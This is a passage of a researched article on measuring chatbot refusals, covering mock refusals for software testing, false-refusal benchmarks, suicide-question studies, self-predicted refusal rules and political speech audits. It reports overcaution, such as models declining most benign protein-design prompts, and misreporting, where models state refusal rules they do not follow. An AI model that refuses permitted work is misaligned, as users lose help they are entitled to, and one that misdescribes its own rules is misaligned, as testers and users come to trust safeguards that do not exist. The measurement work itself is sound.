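The 2003 change to the EICAR definition suggests that Anthropic could have made the API react only when its string was the entire prompt, since it told developers to send the string that way. A copy buried in a web page would then have had no effect. But if a product passed each customer message to Claude as a separate prompt, a message consisting only of the string would still have forced a refusal. Developers also couldn't have used the string to test a refusal late in a long conversation.

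A test flag in the request settings would be safer. An API request keeps its settings, such as the model name and the maximum answer length, separate from the text the model reads, so a web page that adds to the text can't change them. A commenter on Aphyr's blog predicted that Anthropic would move its trigger out of the text in roughly this way. The flag could also let the developer choose the policy category and whether the refusal comes before or during the answer. The provider could label the result as a test so that it doesn't count against the account. A carelessly built product might still let its users change the settings, so the provider could accept the flag only from designated test accounts. Anthropic's guides to refusals don't describe such a flag.

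LiteLLM is a program that passes an application's requests to different AI providers and can try a second model if the first one fails. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes a flag that simulates a content-policy refusal, so that a developer can check whether the second model takes over. Since version 1.85.0, LiteLLM's proxy, the server that applications send their requests to, has ignored this flag, but it still works in tests that call the routing code directly.

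LiteLLM now recommends testing the proxy from a non-production environment with a request that the provider really rejects. Using a separate environment protects the developer's customers from a failed test, but the provider still receives the request and may record it against the developer's account. Developers using Claude may also have to pay for the refusal.

A mock server is a program that imitates a provider's API. The developer points the application at it instead of the real address, so no request reaches the provider. MockServer's *Class LlmRefusalPresets* documents ready-made refusals in Anthropic's format, either empty or with a short message. MockServer can also send ordinary answers piece by piece at a chosen speed, as a real chatbot would.

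Mock servers are especially useful for products that work with several providers, because the providers report blocks differently. MockServer returns an error for a simulated OpenAI block, but a successful response for a simulated block from Google's Gemini or Anthropic. Software written for one format can therefore miss blocks reported in the other.

These tests are reliable only if the mock refusals match real ones. llmposter, another mock server, can return refusals in the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini. The developer chooses a harmless phrase that triggers the refusal, and nothing leaves the developer's computer. In version 0.4.5, refusals don't work with streaming, so a developer can't use them to test how a product handles an answer that stops halfway. The mock Anthropic refusal also contains a sentence of text, whereas a real classifier refusal that comes before any output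 contains none. A product that displays whatever text it receives would appear to work in this test but show real users a blank screen.

Recorded responses can be more accurate. llmposter 0.5.0 adds a record-and-replay feature that saves responses for reuse in later tests. If a developer's ordinary work triggers a refusal, they could save it and replay it without sending the request again. Recordings can go out of date, however. Anthropic's older documentation showed refusals with no policy category, while the current format includes a field for one, so a recording from that period would no longer test everything the software has to read. Developers should compare their saved refusals with the provider's current documentation whenever they adopt a new model.

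## Safe prompts that look dangerous and matched prompts of rising risk

A forced refusal tests the software around a chatbot, but it can't show whether the chatbot declines requests it ought to answer. Testing that requires real prompts, though all of them can be safe. The most useful are lookalike prompts, whose wording or topic resembles something dangerous. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, but a crude safeguard may react to the word "kill". If the chatbot declines to answer, the tester has found a false refusal.

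### Two early collections of lookalike prompts

Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023, the first test set made to check whether chatbots refuse safe prompts that look dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts in ten categories, all written by hand. According to Weidener and colleagues, models tested on it refused plainly safe requests when the wording resembled unsafe content. XSTest also includes 200 similar prompts that a chatbot should refuse, called contrasts, so that a chatbot that never refuses doesn't get a perfect score.

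OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. Justin Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite them until they were benign, then used other models to check the results. They tested 32 models from eight families and found that those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more safe prompts.

OR-Bench's safe prompts began as harmful ones, so its makers had to produce and handle harmful prompts that its users can avoid. Extending the method to a new subject requires the same work. Writing safe prompts by hand avoids this, since the writer can start from an innocent question that happens to contain an alarming word.

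Automatic rewriting also leaves some doubt about the labels. If a rewritten prompt keeps some of the original danger and the checking models miss it, a correct refusal will count as a false one. Hand-written prompts are easier to check, but a small set gives a less precise result. Even if a chatbot answers all 250 of XSTest's safe prompts, its false refusal rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of prompts.

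### False refusal rates in 2026

Current models refuse almost none of XSTest's safe prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 with 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classed it as one. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused in four of the sets, all supposedly safe. OR-Bench-Hard is a part of OR-Bench that earlier models did poorly on, and PHTest and FalseReject are other collections of prompts that look dangerous but are meant to be safe.

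| Model | XSTest (250 prompts) | PHTest, benign part (2,027) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, stopped by classifier | 1.2 | 3.3 | 17.4 | 13.0 |
| Opus 5, declined by model | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 2.3 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 2.8 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
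| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

For the last five models, the table covers only refusals that the model wrote itself. Their providers' filters stopped only 146 of the 7,664 prompts for GPT-5.6 Sol, fewer than 40 for either Gemini model, and almost none for the other two. Opus 5 refused 6.2% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts in its written answers, the lowest rate of the six models. Including the classifier's blocks raises its rate to 23.6%, the third highest.

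XSTest can no longer distinguish these models, because the best and worst written refusal rates differ by only six prompts out of 250. The prompts have also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them or on close copies. A low refusal rate today therefore shows that a chatbot avoids some old mistakes, but it could still refuse new safe prompts that look dangerous.

The harder sets show that a chatbot can avoid false refusals without giving up many correct ones. Haiku 4.5 declined 97.8% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and 45.2% of the safe prompts in FalseReject. Gemini 3 Flash declined 94.9% of the harmful requests and 15.2% of the safe prompts. OR-Bench's finding that safer models refuse more safe prompts is therefore a general tendency, and some models manage the trade-off much better than others.

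Measured refusal rates also depend on how the tester recognises refusals. A common shortcut is to search the start of each answer for stock refusal phrases. On Jordan's prompts, this overcounted refusals for GPT-5 mini (32.8%, against 20.9% according to the judges) because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. It undercounted them for Opus 5 (7.0%, against the judges' 11.5%) because that model's refusals opened conversationally.

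A single refusal doesn't show that a chatbot always refuses a prompt. Jordan sent each refused prompt four more times, except those in the harmful sets. Opus 5 sometimes refused and sometimes answered 10.1% of the prompts with clear enough verdicts. This estimate depends heavily on how a researcher treats answers that the judges disagree about. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranged from 1.1% to 29.1% under different reasonable rules. One try per prompt can give a fair average for a large set, but a tester should send a particular prompt several times before reporting it as a false refusal.

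All these prompts resemble dangerous ones, so the rates are much higher than most users would see. *HealMed* (2026), which tests medical knowledge in nine languages, is closer to ordinary use. Each of four models gave 3,600 answers to open-ended questions. Gemini 3 Flash never explicitly refused, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and the older GPT-4o 0.44%. Nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals were in Swahili and Zulu, so an English-only test would have missed them.

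Companies publish their own figures, but these often leave out the classifiers. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests. In July 2026, it described Opus 5 as having among the lowest false refusal rates of recent models. That fits Opus 5's 6.2% refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard when only refusals written by the model itself are counted, but not the 23.6% that users would have seen. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics, but Anthropic ran that test on Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted customers. The card also reports that the classifiers on Fable 5.1, the public version, still block some benign uses, less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Opus 5's.

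This affected outside tests of Fable 5 when it came out in June 2026. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its general index went to an older Claude model instead of Fable 5. Most of these were science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published two sets of scores, one that accepted the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

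So a chatbot has no single false refusal rate. The same product may refuse almost no medical questions, a quarter of safe prompts chosen to look dangerous, and nearly every question in a field where its classifiers are strict. Someone choosing a chatbot for a biology lab would learn little from its XSTest score and more from testing it on the kind of work the lab does.

### One task at three levels of risk

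Lookalike sets mix many topics and ways of asking, which makes it hard to tell what set off a refusal. A matched set keeps the task the same and varies only the subject's risk. RefusalBench, which Weidener and colleagues ran in May 2026, has 141 prompts about protein design in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group ask for the same kind of help with different proteins.

Public databases and fixed rules determine each protein's risk level:

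- **Benign:** a human protein from Open Targets, a database of possible drug targets, with no biosecurity warning
- **Borderline:** a protein from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, or one that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen
- **Dual-use:** a protein from an organism on the US list of controlled agents or at the highest biosafety level, or one that the protein database UniProt tags as a toxin

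The researchers finalized the prompts before testing, so they couldn't move one to another level after seeing the results. They sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models, with the same short instruction to act as a helpful biology research assistant. Three judge models from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21 then classified each answer by majority vote as full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (deflecting or changing the task), direct refusal or non-responsive. When the researchers later added an NVIDIA model, they kept the AI21 judge but replaced the NVIDIA and Cohere judges with one from Meta, so that NVIDIA's judge would not score NVIDIA's own model.

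The paper defines its main measure, strict refusal, in more than one way. Its methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive answers, but only counting direct and indirect refusals reproduces the published rates. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the dual-use prompts, the first definition gives a rate of 9.0% and the second gives 17.0%.

Strict refusal rates on the 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The table shows eight of the 19 models. The positive controls are 15 additional prompts that any careful model should decline.

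| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Positive controls | J with dual-use | J with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
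| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

The main ranking uses Youden's J, calculated as the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate, without the borderline prompts. Grok 4.20 has the highest score, 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. A second version of J uses the positive controls instead of the dual-use prompts. Grok stays first, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth to second, so anyone who quotes a J from this test should say which version it is.

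False refusals also rose between versions of the same product. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each declined about a third of the benign prompts, while Opus 4.7 declined more than three quarters. When each prompt is scored by the majority of its five tries, Opus 4.7 declined 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had declined. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the model became worse at telling benign prompts from risky ones without becoming safer. The evidence for the extra false refusals is strong, but the test could hardly have detected a gain in safety, because all three versions declined every dual-use prompt and nobody tried to get around the safeguards.

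After adjusting for task and risk level, the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. The plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78 times, because the test included so few Anthropic models. The researchers argue that a filter outside the model was involved, partly because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals share the reason code "safety policy". But the scoring software automatically gave that code to every reply that came back marked as filtered, and no judge read those replies. All of Anthropic's refusals of the positive controls came back marked this way, as did the great majority in a follow-up test, so the shared code probably reflects the scoring rule and is weaker evidence of an outside filter than the filter mark itself.

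The follow-up also tested whether vouching for the user would reduce false refusals. When the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined benign prompts in 37 of 60 tries, up from 25 with the original instruction. The 60 tries cover only 12 different prompts, so chance could explain much of the increase, but the description showed no sign of reducing false refusals.

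### Disputed labels and the need for positive controls

J counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, even though some of these prompts could lead to treatments. The researchers describe the 141 prompts as legitimate research. If all of them should be answered, every refusal of them is a mistake. A score that compares refusals of the positive controls with refusals of all 141 prompts is 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.54 for Grok 4.20. Grok's first place therefore depends on not counting refusals of pathogen research as mistakes.

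The prompts in a group are also less alike than the design suggests. In the paper's printed example, the dual-use prompt labels its target a "select agent", the US term for a controlled pathogen or toxin. It also specifies different software and tighter binding than the benign prompt does. A simple filter could tell the two apart from the label alone, without recognising the protein. Stating the regulatory status of every protein, or of none, would make the comparison fairer.

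All five researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they report running into uneven refusals in their own work. A company that uses chatbots for biology would benefit if providers loosened their safeguards. This interest is a reason to have independent biosecurity specialists judge which refusals were justified, which the researchers acknowledge they didn't arrange. It doesn't make the counts wrong, and outsiders can check them because the main prompts and the code are public.

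The positive controls help distinguish good judgement from never refusing anything, which benign prompts alone can't do. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused the controls only once in 75 tries, so their very low false refusal rates are not evidence of good judgement.

To learn this, the researchers had to write and send requests that a chatbot should decline. Each of these controls asks for practical help with making something more harmful and gives no medical or defensive reason. The researchers sent 15 prompts to 19 models five times each, for a total of 1,425 requests. They keep the wording private and publish only digital fingerprints, which anyone with approved access can use to confirm that the text is unchanged. An outsider can repeat the main test easily but would need access to the text to repeat the controls, and it would be sensible to get the providers'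 permission as well.

The researchers also scored the controls differently, using a program to search the first 600 characters of each answer for strong refusal phrases rather than sending the answers to the judges. The second version of J thus subtracts one rate from another that was measured differently. This difference in scoring may partly explain the odd result for GPT-5.4 Mini, which declined 42.1% of the dual-use prompts but only 10.7% of the more dangerous controls. About a third of its dual-use refusals were indirect, and a search for refusal phrases can easily miss those.

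### Answers that hedge but help

A model partially complies when it does some of the task but leaves out substantive parts and adds caveats. On the dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 17.0%, fully answered 16.2% and partially complied with 64.3%. Counting only refusals groups the partial answers, which were most of its responses, with the full answers.

The omission can make very different models look alike. DeepSeek R1 declined none of the dual-use prompts and Amazon Nova Pro declined 1.3%, so their refusal rates are nearly the same. But DeepSeek R1 hedged on 36.2% of the prompts, while Nova Pro hedged on 2.1% and fully answered almost all of them. The nine leading models counted as often hedging and then helping are the ones that declined fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially complied with at least a tenth.

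The evidence is mixed on whether hedging means a model detected the danger and helped anyway. The judges gave a safety-related reason for only 32.4% of the 540 partial answers from those nine models. Partial compliance and indirect refusals were also more common on benign prompts (18.0% of answers) than on dual-use ones (13.5%). Some models probably switched from hedging to outright refusal as the risk rose, but much of the hedging must have another cause, such as a habit of adding caveats or a gap in the model's knowledge.

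The label also doesn't show how much help the user got. Weidener and colleagues point out that a partial answer could be either a complete procedure with a disclaimer or harmless information about a related topic. Someone who knows the field would have to read the answers to tell these apart. With dual-use prompts, that means collecting and storing text that may itself be dangerous.

The problem is easier with safe prompts, because a partial answer is just worse service. OpenAI checks responses to harmless requests for refusals and for excessive or judgmental caveats, and found fewer of both with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessors. A tester can do the same by reporting full answers, partial answers and refusals separately. If someone needs a working analysis script and the chatbot supplies half of one and a paragraph about safety, counting that as a success would hide the missing half.

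### Suicide-related questions ranked by clinicians

RefusalBench could take its risk levels from existing lists of pathogens and toxins. Most subjects have no such list, so specialists have to rank the risks. In a study published in 2025 by Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, ten psychologists and three psychiatrists independently rated 30 questions about suicide by how much harm a direct answer might do, from very low to very high. The questions covered statistics and policy, suicide attempts, and advice for someone with suicidal thoughts.

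The researchers sent each question 100 times to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and collected 9,000 answers. According to a later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. The review finds that, across the studies it covers, chatbots agree with clinicians reasonably well at the extremes of risk and poorly at intermediate levels.

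A follow-up, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used the same questions to compare answers from chatbots' public websites with answers obtained through an API. In March 2026, the researchers sent each question to each of five chatbots 100 times through its website and 100 times through an API, collecting 30,000 answers in total.

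| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers through the website |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| High | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| All 30 questions | 77.4% | 62.2% |

The API tests used no system prompt. A company that builds a product on an API may therefore get much less protection than its staff see in the public chatbot, unless it adds its own safeguards. Gemini was an exception, giving slightly more direct answers through the website than through the API.

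These percentages are not miss rates, because a direct answer can be the right response even to a worrying message. When someone says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, a good direct answer tells them how to reach a crisis line, and a flat refusal could leave them worse off. The clinicians rated how risky a direct answer would be in general, not what a good answer to each question should contain.

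The category of indirect answers is also very broad, and includes more than refusals and referrals to a helpline. In one published example, a chatbot said that its web search had found nothing, so some of the difference between the website and the API may reflect failed searches. To use these answers to test refusals, a researcher would have to separate refusals from failures and decide which questions a chatbot ought to answer.

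A smaller weakness is in the scoring. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers without information about which chatbot or access route had produced them, but it was given the clinicians' rating of each question. That could have made it more likely to label answers to risky questions as indirect. The effect is probably small, since people who hadn't seen the ratings gave the same label to 289 of 300 answers. There is more uncertainty because only six questions have the very-high rating. Asking each one a hundred times gives a precise result for those six, but much less certainty about similar questions.

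### How closely graded prompts locate the boundary

A graded set of prompts shows roughly where refusals begin. Claude Opus 4.6 declined a third of the benign protein prompts and over 90% of the borderline ones, so most of the increase came between those two levels. Grok 4.20's refusals rose more gradually across the three levels, from 3.0% to 54.0% to 81.7%. With so few levels, neither result shows which property of a borderline protein raises the refusal rate.

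Refusals by Anthropic's models evidently depend on the task as well as the organism. With benign human proteins, the models declined 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. With borderline proteins, they declined every request in seven of the eight kinds of task, but only 35.0% of requests to write analysis scripts. A lab that mostly writes scripts would get far fewer refusals than the overall rate suggests, and one that designs enzymes would get more, even if it works only with harmless human proteins.

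Sometimes refusals don't follow the tester's scale. GPT-5.5 declined 57.9% of benign prompts and 51.9% of borderline ones. Either it judges these requests poorly or it responds to something that the three levels don't capture. The tester would have to compare individual prompts to find out which.

Someone who builds a graded set for their own field can leave out requests that a chatbot ought to decline. They could collect real tasks, ask at least two specialists to rate them before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, and keep only those that every specialist thinks deserve a full answer. Every refusal is then a mistake, and a rise in refusals from the mildest tasks to the most sensitive ones shows how close ordinary work comes to what the chatbot won't answer. Sending each prompt several times, in a new conversation and in random order, reduces the effect of chance and of earlier prompts.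 Such a set can't show whether the chatbot would refuse the requests it should.

RefusalBench illustrates that limit. Mistral Large 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super looked similar on the main prompts. Each declined 0.4% of the benign prompts, while Mistral's model declined 0.9% of the dual-use prompts and NVIDIA's declined 6.8%. On the positive controls, Mistral's model declined 1 of 75 tries and NVIDIA's declined 67 of 75.

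## Asking a model what it would refuse

Safe prompts can't show whether a chatbot would decline dangerous ones, so a tester may ask the model what it would refuse. The tester can ask general questions, such as which subjects the model won't discuss or what its rule on weapons is, or show the model a specific request and ask whether it would refuse.

A tester can ask a model which topics it would refuse without writing a dangerous request. If the tester instead pastes in a dangerous request and asks whether the model would refuse it, the provider still receives the request and its classifiers can still flag it. The tester still avoids collecting harmful output, since the model only has to reply yes or no.

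### Asking for a list of topics

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, call the search for everything a model won't discuss "refusal discovery". To measure how well a search works, they needed a model whose refused topics were already known. They chose Tulu-3-8B, a small model whose developers published the data used to train it to refuse, which cover 36 topics.

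Asking Tulu directly to list its forbidden topics recovered about 77% of them. The researchers also built a crawler, a program that repeatedly gets a model to name sensitive topics, checks which ones the model refuses and uses those to find more. The crawler recovered about 83%. That matches the paper's results table, which adds up to 30 of the 36 topics, but the abstract reports 31.

Plain asking found 77% of the topics overall, but it found all 16 that concern harm, such as malicious uses, misinformation and invasions of privacy. Four of the eight topics it missed are requests that treat the model as a person.

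But these percentages don't count wrong answers. A model that named every sensitive subject it could would score well even if it was willing to discuss half of them, so the tester has to check the list. Rager and colleagues first tried a harmless check, asking the model what it thought of each topic. This detected refusals on openly sensitive topics such as fraud, but not refusals that depend on how the user asks. They then had the model write six requests for help with each topic, sent them back to it, and counted the topic as refused if the model refused at least half. This check is more thorough, but on a dangerous topic it can send dangerous requests from the tester's account, even though the model wrote them.

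Plain asking worked much less well on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It produced familiar subjects such as human trafficking, fraud and self-harm. But it missed the political refusals that the crawler found, which covered Taiwan, human rights, censorship and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The model may have been repeating a conventional list of things chatbots avoid, which it could have learned from writing about AI. If so, plain asking will tend to miss the refusals that a tester wouldn't already have guessed.

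The crawler can't fill this gap for most commercial chatbots because it relies on a feature that OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's APIs did not offer when Rager and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Asking for the rule on one topic

A tester who already has a topic in mind can ask the model for its rule on it. Mittal (2026) did this for 45 topics with four models in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asking what each model does by default, what exceptions it makes and whether the wording of a request matters. Mittal then sent the models prompts from public test sets, in new conversations, and calculated how often their behaviour matched their stated rules. A score of 1 means a model always did what its rules implied.

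| Model | Topics it claimed always to refuse | Topics with no clear rule | Match between rules and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two models that most often stated they would refuse every request on a topic were the worst at following their stated rules. In most of the mismatches, a model stated an absolute rule and then helped with a request that the rule covered. This is the worse kind of error for a safety tester, because anyone who trusted the stated rule would believe in a safeguard that didn't exist.

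Some of the broken rules weren't needed to prevent harm, though. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to always refuse religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. It broke this rule on all ten basic prompts about the topic. The post is harmless, so the fault is in the model's description of itself. Mittal may have encouraged such overstatement by asking for precise, testable criteria and warning the model that its behaviour would be checked.

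A stated rule may also describe a model's behavior fairly well when a request is worded plainly but poorly when the same request is reworded. The test included 450 basic harmful prompts and 9,000 reworded versions of them. Even if all four models had broken their rules on every basic prompt, the reworded versions would account for at least 87% of the 14,072 mismatches.

A model can also decline to describe its rules. When Mittal asked o4-mini about its rules on hate speech, it replied only that it couldn't share that. o4-mini's high score leaves out the 13 topics for which it gave no clear rule. With a penalty for those topics, the score falls to 0.57, about the same as GPT-4.1's. Mittal describes the judge model that sorted the rules into types as external to the test, but it was DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models tested. The sorting is still reasonably reliable, and a different judge,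 GPT-4o, agreed with 87% of the decisions.

### Asking for a prediction about one request

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models could predict their own refusals of specific requests. The study used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with three wordings of each. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each request and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Gondil then sent the same request in a fresh conversation, where the model had no record of its prediction, and compared the response with the prediction.

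The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. A request is "inconsistent" if the model refused some wordings of it and answered others. The ranges for inconsistent requests cover both those the model mostly answered and those it mostly refused.

| Model | All requests | Consistently answered | Consistently refused | Inconsistent | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
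| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 77.8–78.8 | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 100 | 75.0 | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 95.8 | 66.0–69.1 | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 98.9 | 55.6–66.7 | 3.29 | −0.86 |

The last two columns give sensitivity (d′) and bias (c), calculated from each model's predictions with the signal detection formulas in the first section. Sensitivity measures how well the predictions separate requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. Bias shows which outcome the model tends to predict regardless of the request, and a negative value means it tends to predict refusal.

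Suppose two models each predict whether they will refuse each of 200 requests, then refuse 100 and answer the other 100. The first predicted refusal for 90 of the requests it refused and 10 of those it answered, so it was right 90% of the time, with a d′ of 2.56 and no bias. The second predicted refusal for 98 of the requests it refused and 31 of those it answered. Its d′ is almost the same, at 2.55, but its c is −0.78 and it was right only 83.5% of the time. It can tell the two groups apart about as well as the first model, but it predicts refusal too readily.

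Llama has the same problem. Its sensitivity was slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but it was the least accurate of the four because it kept predicting refusals that didn't happen. A tester could correct for this bias, but would have to measure it first.

Easy requests also raise the overall accuracy figures. Two thirds of the 300 requests are in the three safer levels, and the models refused only 0.3% of requests even at the third level, which Gondil calls borderline. A model that predicted it would answer every request in these levels would almost always be right. Requests at the fourth level, "likely harmful", were harder to predict, and the models refused 57% of them. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions were wrong for 20.7% of these requests, compared with 9.0% at the borderline level.

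The predictions were of little use for requests that a model handled inconsistently. With three wordings of a request, an inconsistent model responds one way to two of them and the other way to the third, so always guessing its more common response would be right about 67% of the time. The Claude models did somewhat better than that, GPT-5.2 did about as well, and Llama did no better or worse. Testers would most like predictions for these requests, because the model's behaviour is hardest to guess.

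Claude Sonnet 4 made 63 wrong predictions, and in 60 of them it predicted a refusal and then answered. If the request were dangerous, a tester who relied on such a prediction would not find out that the model answers it. GPT-5.2's errors were more evenly split, with 45 of this kind and 55 in which it predicted an answer and then refused.

A model's stated confidence helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest confidence for 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. Gondil suggests trusting such predictions and sending the rest to a person. But only 76.3% of Llama's highest-confidence predictions were right, which is lower than its overall rate, and GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence for 80% of its wrong predictions.

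The results depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals, meaning responses in which the model declines part of a request and offers something else. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, and Llama overtakes it with 79.7%. Gondil asked the models only whether they would refuse, so a model could predict its answer correctly and still get the label wrong.

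Checking the predictions required real dangerous requests. The most harmful level came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and each request went to the model once for the prediction and again for the answer. Good predictions on safe prompts don't guarantee good predictions on dangerous ones, so a tester who checks only safe prompts has little reason to trust the model's predictions about dangerous ones. In the table, Llama was right about 68.7% of the requests it consistently answered and 98.9% of those it consistently refused, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly more accurate on the requests it answered than on those it refused.

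### What the model does not know

A model has no direct way of knowing what a separate classifier will do, so even a perfect description of its own behaviour would not cover the whole chatbot. In Mittal's test, a prompt to o4-mini about hunting a person returned an error from the content filter of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, before the model had written anything. Mittal counted this as a refusal, so some of o4-mini's apparent consistency may be due to Azure's filter. On a product with strict classifiers, such as Claude Opus 5, the model's description of its own behaviour would leave out many of the refusals that users meet.

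The model's account can also go out of date without any visible change to the product. SpeechMap, a volunteer-run project that tests whether models will write controversial speech, found that xAI's Grok 4 Fast fully complied with about 78% of its requests. xAI then changed the system prompt and asked for a retest, and the score rose to 94.1% with reasoning on and 97.9% with it off. On a later model, Grok 4.20, SpeechMap measured 98.2% with reasoning and 62.6% without, so an answer from one mode may not hold in the other.

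Rager and colleagues found that compressing a model can also cause refusals. The company Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its political censorship and released the result as R1-1776. The full version discussed the politically sensitive topics that the researchers tried. A compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing, refused ten groups of topics that the full version answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API was running a compressed version, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Testing only the full model would have missed these refusals, so it is important to test the version that customers use.

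### Audits of political speech

Testers can use political speech to compare a model's stated rules with its behaviour without sending dangerous requests. For example, asking for a rude poem about the president is legal in most democracies, and a full answer does no serious harm.

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, sent ten models requests about leaders and governments in ten places and collected 13,524 responses. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). When asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. All the requests came from Australia, so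 none of the restrictive laws applied to the person asking.

The models often explained their refusals with rules that they didn't follow. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and one refusal included the claim that it makes no such material about any political figure in any country. Yet it made the flyer all five times against Donald Trump and all five times against King Charles. Anyone who had asked the model for its rule on protest flyers might have received the same false answer, and could have found that it was false with a few harmless requests.

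The Board's pooled figures are more reliable than some of its figures for single models. Its text gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of zero for flyers and limericks, but one of its tables gives 25% for that model's responses about Taiwan. The labels on several other models' rates appear to be swapped. Claude Sonnet 4's rates match in the text and the table, at about 16% for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones. The Board also switched off the cloud providers' content filters, so its results describe the models and not any finished chatbot.

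SpeechMap is larger, with 569,000 responses from 269 models. About 64% of the responses fully complied, 28% were refusals and 7% were evasive. A judge model sorts the responses. When SpeechMap replaced its judge, about 5% of the individual verdicts changed, but the overall percentages moved by less than 0.2 points. Individual models' rates changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance rate, for example, fell from 34.9% to 29.0% on the same answers. Audits like this are therefore better for showing broad trends than for comparing two models with similar rates. The Future of Free Speech ran more than 500 political and social prompts and found that refusals had declined since 2024, and that Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the most restrictive of the models it tested.

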